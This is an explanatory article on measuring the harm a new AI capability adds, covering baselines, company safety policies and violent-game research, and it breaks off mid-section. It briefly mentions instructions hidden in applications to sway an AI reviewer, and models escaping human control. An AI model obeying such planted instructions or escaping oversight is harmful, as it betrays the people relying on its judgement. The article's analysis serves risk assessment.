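# Measuring how much harm a new AI capability adds to what was already possible

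## What marginal harm means

Marginal harm is the harm that a new capability adds beyond what people could already do without it. Its size matters whenever someone decides whether to release, restrict or add safeguards to a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request). Such a system can help a person commit fraud, break into computers or plan violence. Search engines, image editors, library books and knowledgeable friends can too, so a list of harmful uses does not show how much harm the system adds.

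A lawsuit in Florida depends partly on this point. A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. In May 2026 the family of one of those killed sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had helped the suspect plan the attack. Prosecutors make a similar allegation, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied wrongdoing. According to PBS, OpenAI's spokesman said ChatGPT had supplied "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet".

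Even if that reply is accurate, it shows only that the material was available elsewhere. It doesn't show whether the suspect would have looked for it, found it, understood it and acted on it. The same question arose in an earlier case, in which a man blew up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. In *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, Lazzaro (2025) granted that the information had come from the internet and was available by other means, but pointed out that a chatbot makes it easier to get and that a barrier to entry is sometimes a good thing.

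### The definition and its missing half

To make the question exact, fix a population, a period and a kind of harm. Write H₁ for the harm that occurs if the new capability is available, and H₀ for the harm that occurs in the same population over the same period if it is not. Then:

marginal harm = E(H₁) − E(H₀)

E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths has the same expected harm as 5 certain deaths. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems, also defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, following a US government standard that combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. Marginal harm can be negative. If a model helps programmers repair software flaws faster than it helps attackers exploit them, E(H₁) falls below E(H₀).

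Once the capability is available, H₀ is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people, or the same society, without it. Statisticians call H₁ and H₀ "potential outcomes". Jerzy Neyman proposed the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to non-randomised studies. Only one of the two outcomes happens, and more data about it will not reveal the other. Investigators in Florida could read every message the suspect sent and still not know what he would have done with a search engine.

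Researchers have to estimate the outcome they can't observe from other people or other times that are similar enough to the case. The cleanest way is a randomised trial, which splits volunteers by chance into a group with the model and a group without it, so that on average the groups differ only in access. Even a trial gives only the average effect across the group, not the effect on a particular member. The effect on a whole society is harder to estimate because there is no otherwise identical society where the model was never released.

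### Absolute risk, marginal harm and uplift

Suppose a country suffers 1,000 frauds of some kind in a year with a new model on the market, and would have suffered 960 without it. The absolute risk, meaning the total expected harm from all causes, is 1,000 frauds, and the marginal harm is 40. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, using "marginal risk", the usual term in the AI literature. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. A police force planning its fraud unit needs the total, whereas a regulator wondering what would change if the model were unavailable needs the marginal figure. The marginal figure also depends on what the model is compared with, such as no AI at all, the models of 2023, or a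 rival's current product. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers are inconsistent about specifying this baseline.

Uplift is narrower than either. It is the gain in what a person can accomplish when given access to an AI model, and researchers can measure it in a controlled trial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a company's safety policy that sets danger thresholds at "material uplift" beyond other public research and tools, to be determined by such trials. The paper criticizes the policy for never specifying how much uplift counts as material.

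The harm a model adds can be larger or smaller than its uplift suggests, even if the uplift is measured precisely. Suppose 1,000 cyberattacks are attempted each year and 2 percent of them, or 20, succeed. A model that raises the success rate to 3 percent adds 10 successful attacks. If the model also makes attacks so cheap that attempts rise to 3,000, then 90 succeed, and the model has added 70. A trial that measures only success per attempt would show the same gain of one percentage point in both cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore separates "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that an attack works) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims). A model may also double people's scores on a test of dangerous knowledge but add no harm, if nobody who wants to use that knowledge gets past the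 later obstacles to causing damage.

### Why ratios mislead

Studies often report their results as a risk ratio, the rate in the exposed group divided by the rate in the unexposed group. Marginal harm is a difference, and the same ratio can correspond to a small difference or a large one.

| Rate without the capability | Rate at a risk ratio of 1.4 | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 70 in 100 | 20 more per 100 |
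| 5 in 100 | 7 in 100 | 2 more per 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.4 more per 100,000 |

The risk is 40 percent higher in every row, a ratio of 1.4. The number of added cases equals the starting rate multiplied by the ratio minus one, then by the number of people exposed. When a technology has a very large audience, even a small increase in the rate can add many cases. An extra 0.4 cases per 100,000 people amounts to 400 cases among 100 million. Ratios are useful mainly for applying a result from one population to another with a different starting rate, but researchers still need that second starting rate to calculate the added harm.

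Three more terms recur in this kind of work. Substitution is the use of a new means in place of an older one, which makes some of the observed harm not added harm. For example, if a man uses an image generator to fake a compromising photograph that he would otherwise have faked in Photoshop, his victim is no worse off than if he had used Photoshop. Spillover is an effect on people who do not use the technology, such as a woman shown in a faked photograph. A proxy outcome is something measurable that stands in for a harm that researchers cannot observe directly or ethically produce. For instance, researchers cannot let anyone build a biological weapon, so they may instead score the information that volunteers gather about such weapons.

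### The 2024 dispute over open-weight models

The idea became prominent in AI policy through a debate about "open-weight" models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, alter it, remove its safeguards and run it on a private machine, and the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. Supporters of open release said it would benefit research, competition and transparency, while opponents feared that criminals and terrorists would gain most. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the matter, and the task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce.

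Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, many of them at Princeton and Stanford, thought the two sides were not addressing each other's arguments. They had already urged policymakers to consider marginal risk in a policy brief, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records. In February 2024, their paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* turned that advice into a framework. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. This definition is narrower than the general formula because it leaves out accidents and other unintended harms.

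The framework's cautionary example is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study published in October 2023. It examined what a malicious user could learn from an open language model about making pandemic pathogens, and concluded that policymakers should avoid the spread of model weights. It did not check how much of the same information was on the internet. OpenAI and the research institute RAND then ran studies that did. According to Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary from the team behind the framework, neither study found that participants with a language model did significantly better than participants with the internet alone. Those results apply to the models of that time.

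The framework has six steps, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, for instance, because finding flaws in software and writing malicious programs need separate analyses.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters against fraudulent email or laws against abusive images.
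4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A language model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk that was already there; an image model that users can adapt to produce sexual pictures of a particular person creates a new one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps with AI tools of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

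In terms of the formula, steps two and three describe the world without open models, step four estimates the difference, and step five assesses how much of that difference would remain once defenders adapted.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven existing studies, one for each kind of misuse that people had linked to open models. Only the study of child sexual abuse material passed every step. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up under 1 percent of such material on the forums examined, traced most of the computer-generated images to openly available models, and described the added burden on moderators and police. On the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues found partial evidence in the studies of scams with cloned voices and sexual images made without consent, but nothing adequate in those of personalised email fraud,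 cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. The disinformation study is typical of these four. It showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that the propaganda works, and it did not count the cost of spreading it, which probably exceeds the cost of writing it.

A study can be incomplete without being wrong, as the paper points out, and a lack of evidence for added risk does not show that the risk is low. The paper considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for decades and defenders could use the new ones too. This assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved, so it is best read as a judgement about early 2024. The paper considered the marginal risk substantial for faked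 sexual images. Photoshop had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people without skill produce them in vast amounts, there were already real victims, and the models could run on an ordinary laptop or phone, where no one could withdraw them.

One reader soon took "marginal" to mean "small" and protested that victims would hardly agree that the risks were low, citing a company that had lost $25 million to a faked video of its finance chief. The authors replied that they meant the risk of open models compared with closed models and with other technology such as the internet, which can be large. The $25 million loss is part of the absolute risk. How much of it counts as marginal risk depends on whether the fraudsters could have managed the same deception with other tools.

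The framework also has acknowledged limits. It does not weigh added risks against added benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, and it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

In its July recommendations, NTIA (2024) favoured monitoring open models over restricting them, based on an analysis of marginal risk. It counted only risks greater than those from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe models did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one. It also conceded that evidence meeting all three conditions was hard to find. Most research examines models that are already released, so proof of a serious added risk might come only when nobody could withdraw the weights. The argument over open models has continued, with MacCarthy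 (2026) objecting in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a new voluntary federal safety review apparently leaves them out.

Researchers in other fields have been trying for much longer to isolate what a new medium adds to harms that already existed. Psychologists studying violent video games had to separate the effect of playing from the aggression that players would have shown anyway. Researchers studying social media have had to do the same with distress among teenagers. Those studying suicide contagion, the rise in suicides that can follow prominent coverage of one, have had to account for deaths that would have occurred without the coverage. These fields have had years, in some cases decades, to make mistakes and find some of them.

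## Choosing the baseline

Every estimate of marginal harm depends on what "without the new capability" means. The country in the earlier example has 1,000 frauds a year with a new model on the market and would have had 960 without it. The 960 assumes that people still had all the older AI models. Suppose there would have been 700 with no modern AI at all. The new model then adds 40 frauds a year, and the new and old models together add 300. Both figures are correct, but a company that publishes only one of them can make the same product look nearly harmless or very dangerous.

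Alaga and Chen name the two approaches in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The difference between the two results, here 260 frauds, is the harm that earlier models already cause. Switching from a pre-AI to a post-AI baseline removes those frauds from a developer's reports but does not prevent any of them.

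### Six possible comparisons

A comparison with no AI at all suits a government that wants to know how much danger the technology as a whole has created. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario such as a cyberattack into parameters and estimates each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. It then estimates how much language models change the result. This method is harder to apply to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because a world without AI has no such harm to measure. A no-AI baseline is also little help in judging a single product, since banning the newest model in the fraud example would prevent 40 frauds, not 300.

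A baseline fixed at a past date lets developers compare test results from different years, and it suits danger thresholds meant to last through many releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, whereas Anthropic has used the models of 2023, so help that a 2023 chatbot could already give counts as added under OpenAI's baseline but not under Anthropic's. Researchers can approximate a past baseline in a trial by giving the control group an older model, but they cannot recreate the other conditions of that time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pointed out in 2025 that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a fixed baseline ignores.

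A developer's previous model is the natural comparison for deciding whether old safety tests still apply. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one already placed below its "High" danger threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends new tests of the affected parts whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the model's design, its tools or the way it is released. This comparison works well for deciding when to test, but using it to judge whether a model is safe assumes that the previous model was acceptable and can miss a long series of small increases.

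A competitor's model is a useful baseline for a regulator considering whether to restrict one company but not its rivals. It shows what the restriction would achieve if no other company changed its plans. This assumption is weak because companies watch one another and respond.

The best openly available model is the most important baseline for decisions about publishing a model's weights or guarding them against theft. A thief gains little from stealing weights no better than those anyone can download. But each open release permanently raises the level against which developers judge the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other models, rather than with the web, can be valuable for measuring marginal risk, but says that making open releases depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open release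 is bad policy. An open model may also be capable but awkward to run, so a similar model in a popular phone app can still add harm.

The sixth baseline is the human or software process that an AI system would replace. An office that wants a language model to assess grant applications needs to know whether the model would make worse decisions than the current reviewers, and has little interest in how the model could help a terrorist.

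### When nobody knows the right answer

Comparing an AI system with the process it replaces would be easy if organisations knew which decisions were correct. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why they often don't. Sometimes the answer is unknowable. For example, a court cannot learn how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Sometimes the answer comes years late, as when a supplier's fraud surfaces long after the contract. Finding the answer may take too much expert time, or an organisation may prefer not to track how accurate its staff are.

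Researchers at Australia's national science agency estimate only the difference in risk between the new system and the existing one, using things an evaluator can observe. One is predictability, meaning whether a system gives the same answer when given the same case again or in different words. Another is capability, such as task success and speed. The evaluator can also set the two systems against each other in automatically scored games, for instance by having each try to change the other's position. One system ranks above another only if it does no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluator calls the systems incomparable and lists further tests that could settle the ranking.

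The team tried part of the framework on an organisation that assesses written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The team proposed replacing one of the two people with a language model. Human and AI scores were both stable when repeated, but their levels differed systematically, and a person and the model generally agreed less than two people did. The AI scores also showed a mild shift that might favour large vendors. Reviews became faster, but the new process was open to new attacks, such as instructions hidden in an application to sway the model. Under the framework's ranking rule, if one process is faster but less secure, the two could not be ranked against each other.

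This approach can mislead if the existing process is bad. Chen and colleagues assume that the human process carries a tolerable risk, though they acknowledge that such processes are often biased and that few organisations measure the bias. If the reviewers were unfair, a model that copied their unfairness would score well for agreement, even though a model that disagreed with them might judge better. The case study also assumes that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards, which a risk assessment should test.

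### How small increases accumulate

Suppose a society suffers 100 incidents of some harm a year, and each new AI model raises the current annual total by 10 percent.

| Release | Incidents a year | Added since the previous release | Added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 161 | 15 | 61 |
| 10 | 259 | 24 | 159 |

If each release increases harm by 10 percent, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6 and twenty by 6.7. Every model would still pass a rule that allowed each one up to 15 percent more harm than its predecessor. A rule that capped the total at 150 incidents would stop the fifth release.

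As with risk ratios, the constant percentage hides how many incidents each release adds. The tenth release adds more than twice as many as the first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms.

A limit on each release doesn't restrict how often companies release models. A developer whose next model would add 61 percent could reach the same increase in five releases, each 10 percent above the last. If five companies each made one such release every three months, the ten releases in the table would take half a year.

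The 10 percent is an illustration. A new model may add no risk if it duplicates help that people can already get, and better defences may lower the total. But the arithmetic shows why several groups have warned about baselines that move with each release. The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline to judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, while many AI developers rely on differences from baselines they choose themselves. Total risk could then rise without anyone detecting it.

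*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because, although each company can report what its own model adds, someone has to add up the contributions from all companies, and no company can reduce the total alone.

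### What company policies compare with

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks describing how they intend to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. The table lists the versions they examined.

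| Company | Version | How other models enter the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
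| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

In their policies, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with others to judge whether it is dangerous, while Anthropic and OpenAI made the comparison to decide how much protection a model known to be dangerous needs. Under Meta's test, oddly, neither of two equally dangerous models from different companies might be "critical", because the catastrophe could still occur using the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Google DeepMind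 for letting comparisons with competitors justify releasing a model without giving a method for balancing safety against innovation.

Anthropic has changed its position most. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened this into the broader clause in the table, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it might lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not lower the safeguards already in place.

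The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 combines several baselines. One of its danger thresholds covers models that let a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons for which it would "otherwise" have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best models of 2023. This is a pre-AI baseline in Alaga and Chen's sense, and it does not change when a rival releases a new model.

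Anthropic also commits to reporting the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide.

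These rules make a marginal argument more visible and harder to use casually, but they don't set a total level of risk above which Anthropic must stop. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the company's earlier commitment to pause makes it more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and they note that it still largely evaluates its own work. On balance they prefer an openly conditional policy to a promise the company would probably not keep. They argue that keeping the promise along with its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

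OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but it considers other companies' models when deciding how well to protect its own. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks only capabilities that could produce "net new" severe harm, meaning an outcome that nobody could achieve with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without advanced AI. For AI research, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Once a model has crossed a threshold, an internal group judging its safeguards also considers the risk from other companies' models. When a rival has released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces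 the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI may soon replace these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets European and Californian law, while stating that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework because its models were nearing the most severe thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the old framework on September 1, when, in *Path to Astra*, it rated a model "Critical" for the first time because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without a person guiding each step. The clause about rivals also covers "Critical" models, so a competitor that released an equally capable model with weak safeguards could give OpenAI grounds to relax its own.

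European rules are less settled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the EU AI Act, separates safety measures from security measures such as protecting model weights against theft. According to Williams and colleagues, the code's Commitment 6, on security, appears to let companies judge their risk relative to open models. They found it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety, and concluded that the Act itself leaves the question open.

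### The case for comparing with competitors

Companies that use competitor baselines argue that safeguards on one model may barely reduce the total risk if a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI writes in its framework that a rival's unsafe release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Google DeepMind argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic reasoned that its own models would add little risk if a rival already offered the same capability without safeguards.

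Anthropic's 2026 policy also argues that if one careful developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might end up less safe as a result. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a fixed standard could put companies that keep to it at a disadvantage if others do not. A company that holds this view can still consider the total risk unacceptable but argue that it cannot fix the problem alone. Anthropic accordingly calls for outside parties to govern all the relevant developers.

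### Why the comparison may fail

A company that wants to use this argument has to know what its rivals' models can do and how well they are protected. Judging a model's abilities is difficult even when the model is the company's own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues point out that a rival's published test results may exaggerate its model's abilities or rest on different tests, and that the rival may keep its safeguards secret. Either problem can lead a company to conclude wrongly that it may relax its own safeguards. Competitive pressure encourages the same mistake, and the frameworks Williams and colleagues reviewed did not explain how companies would make these assessments.

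Even with perfect information, a second unprotected model adds nothing only if everyone who would misuse it already knows about the first and can easily use it. Suppose 100 people a year want help with an attack, and one obscure model will give it. If all 100 know about that model and can easily use it, another company can drop its safeguards without changing the outcome. If only 70 do, the other 30 may get help for the first time when a famous chatbot becomes permissive. Williams and colleagues doubt that malicious users would know which model is the most dangerous or could always switch to it easily. They also think a second model would probably bring some extra benefit, because people can combine models with different strengths.

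The existence of an unprotected rival is an even weaker argument for dropping protections against accidental harm, because this harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose an unprotected chatbot gives dangerous health advice that injures 1 in 100,000 users a year. A rival with 50 million users would cause 500 injuries a year. If a company with 200 million different users then dropped protections that had prevented such advice, it would cause 2,000 more.

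Adding models can also raise the chance of a disaster that needs only one failure. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second, independent model with the same chance nearly doubles the total, to 1.99 percent. Another model adds less when the total risk is already high. With nine independent models, each carrying a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 87 percent, and a tenth raises it to 89 percent. The tenth model's developer could truthfully say that it added less than three percentage points, and so could each of the others. Each developer's marginal contribution looks small, even though withdrawing all ten models would remove the whole risk.

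So the disagreement depends largely on whether one company's choice affects the others. If rivals will act the same way regardless, the marginal figure is a fair guide to what the company's own safeguards achieve. If they copy one another, the calculation leaves out the harm that follows when one company relaxes its safeguards and others do the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raised this problem in 2024, warning that if companies also counted the systems they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Williams and colleagues describe how one careless company could cause standards to drop suddenly, or many individually defensible decisions could lower them gradually. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival guards against standards falling to the lowest level, but two companies could still lower their standards along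 with a third's while each stayed slightly more protective than it.

### How other industries use comparisons

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they found is in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add relatively little risk by working with a virus that many others already hold. But those laboratories, unlike AI companies, work under strict regulatory oversight.

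Other industries do use relative standards, but generally to prevent a decline in safety. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French initials for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway that replaces its signalling must at least match the safety of the old system, so total risk does not rise. The MARIA comparison is similar because it also involves a new process replacing an old one. A new AI model usually joins its rivals on the market instead of replacing them, so total risk can rise even if the model is no worse than the others. GAMAB also takes the state of the art as its standard, whereas clauses about competitors take effect when a rival's protections are weak.

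Courts have also faced the argument that a harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could say that its failure to protect him made no difference, because the other four would have made him ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

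## Choosing an outcome: lessons from violent-game research

After choosing a baseline, researchers need to choose an outcome to measure with and without the new technology. Psychologists who wanted to know whether violent video games make people violent could not measure violence directly. No ethics committee would let them provoke an assault, and assaults are so rare that there would probably be none in an experiment on a few hundred students. So they studied aggression, which psychologists commonly define as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm. This includes insults and shoves as well as stabbings. But even a shove is hard to produce ethically in a laboratory, so most experimenters measured something milder.

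### Noise blasts as a stand-in for violence

The usual substitute is the competitive reaction time task. It descends from a method published in 1967, in which participants believed they were giving each other electric shocks. Later researchers replaced the shocks with unpleasant noise. In an experiment on games, volunteers first play a violent or a non-violent game. These sessions are short: Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, put the median at 15 minutes across the experiments in two major reviews. The task then runs roughly as follows, with details from the version that Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues (2021) describe in *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*:

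1. The experimenter tells the participant that an opponent is ready for a contest of reaction speed. There is no opponent.
2. Before each round, the participant chooses the volume and length of a noise that the opponent will supposedly hear after losing. Both scales run from 0 to 10, up to a maximum of 100 decibels for five seconds.
3. A rectangle on the screen turns from yellow to red, and the participant clicks as fast as possible.
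4. The computer announces a win or a loss, following a sequence fixed in advance. After a loss, the participant hears a noise that the opponent has supposedly chosen.
5. After 25 or 30 rounds, the researchers turn the participant's settings into a score. They treat louder and longer noises as more aggressive.

The fifth step was the weak point because researchers had no agreed way to combine the 60 numbers that thirty rounds produce. Some used only the first round, before the "opponent" had provoked anyone. Others averaged the volume over all rounds, multiplied volume by length or by the square root of length, or counted how often a participant chose a volume of 8 or more. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 methods in the literature and applied them to data from three of their own experiments.

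In one of these, 84 people played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 3. Half had a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, and the other half fired tennis balls from a toy gun. Players of the violent version chose both very loud and very quiet noises more often. These tendencies largely cancelled out in the averages, most of which showed no significant difference. A researcher could therefore have published the conclusion that violence in games increases aggression, based on the very loud noises, that it reduces aggression, based on the very quiet ones, or that it makes no significant difference, based on most of the averages.

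Lobbestael and colleagues report that by 2016 Elson had counted 157 scoring methods in 130 publications. Most had appeared only once, and researchers rarely explained their choice. Being able to choose among scores makes false alarms more likely. When there is no effect, a conventional significance test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, but picking the best of 13 independent scores would raise the chance to 49 percent. Scores from the same task overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. This can happen without cheating. In an experiment published in 2000, three of four scores showed no significant difference, and the researchers still wrote of a "convergence of findings".

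In *The competitive reaction time task*, Warburton and Bushman (2019) defend the method on the grounds that its flexibility lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* found that the task's links with personality traits vary only slightly with the scoring method, which is some evidence that the choice of method matters little. But those links concern stable differences between people. The effect of playing a game for 15 minutes is probably much smaller, and a change of scoring can more easily create or erase a small effect.

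### Whether the noise predicts violence

Even a perfectly standardised score could measure the wrong thing. Supporters of the task point out that people choose harsher noises after provocation or alcohol, both of which also make aggression outside the laboratory more likely. They add that the settings correlate with people's own reports of recent aggressive acts. Critics reply that a participant may choose a loud noise to distract an opponent, or to match the noise the opponent sent. In one of the experiments Elson and colleagues reanalysed, the opponent's previous setting alone explained about a third of the variation in a participant's choices.

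The critics also object to the reasoning behind some of the validity evidence. Setting a loud noise is not a form of violence just because aggressive people set louder noises in the laboratory and commit more violence outside it. The psychologists Tedeschi and Quigley compared this to hot weather, which makes people drink more and, in experiments, rate strangers more harshly, though nobody would use thirst to measure harsh judgement.

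Some researchers extrapolated far beyond the noise settings. In a 2007 experiment, students who had read a Bible passage in which God sanctions violence chose louder noises, and the researchers suggested that selective reading of scripture could make religious extremists more brutal. The task probably measures some kind of hostility. But nobody knows how many extra assaults, if any, correspond to an extra point on the volume scale, so even if researchers were certain of an effect on the noise, they could not use it to estimate marginal harm.

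Lobbestael and colleagues tried to solve the scoring problem by pooling data from 423 people to see which rounds grouped together. The rounds fell into two groups, before and after the first unpleasant noise, and the researchers recommend calculating one average for each. Their scores were related to questionnaires on aggression and narcissism, which is better evidence than most earlier methods had, although these questionnaires don't measure violence. The task is still in use. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, published in June 2026, used a version with a different range of volumes.

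### The dispute over the size of the effect

Most of the argument since 2010 has been about a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two things go together. Squaring it gives the share of variation in one that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1 percent. If teenagers were split into two halves by how much they play violent games, and both play and aggression followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that about 53 in 100 of the heavier players were more aggressive than the typical teenager, compared with 47 in 100 of the lighter players. With a correlation of 0.21, the figures would be 57 and 43.

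The higher number comes from a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Craig Anderson and colleagues, which covered more than 130 research reports and over 130,000 participants. In the experiments that met the team's quality criteria, the average correlation between violent play and aggressive behaviour was about 0.21. The team concluded that violent games were a causal risk factor for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings. *Much Ado About Nothing* (2010), a published comment on the meta-analysis, objected that meta-analyses of outcomes closer to serious aggression had found little.

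A meta-analysis can include only the studies that researchers can find. If journals prefer positive results, or researchers don't publish disappointing ones, the average effect comes out too high. This publication bias is detectable because a small study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large. When the insignificant results go missing, the small studies that remain show unusually large effects. Anderson's team had checked for bias and found little. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, applied other tests to the same data and found a good deal of bias in the experiments. After correction, the experimental effect on aggressive behaviour was very small. The experiments that Anderson's team had rated best showed the strongest signs of bias.

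Hilgard calculated that, if one of these corrections was right, an experiment would need about 960 participants to detect the effect. Four out of five of the "best-practice" experiments had fewer than 140, so they had a poor chance of detecting an effect of that size even if it was real (low statistical power).

Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied with further corrections. They accepted that selective publication had harmed knowledge of the subject, but many of their adjusted figures were close to the original, and they concluded that the literature had overstated the effect only modestly. Neither side could inspect the missing studies, so every correction had to infer them from the published ones, and the results depend on what is assumed about why studies go missing.

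The survey results held up better in the reanalysis. Across 37 studies with 29,113 participants, the correlation between violent game play and aggression stayed at about 0.21 after correction. But a survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether violent games make teenagers aggressive or aggressive teenagers choose violent games.

#### Following the same children over time

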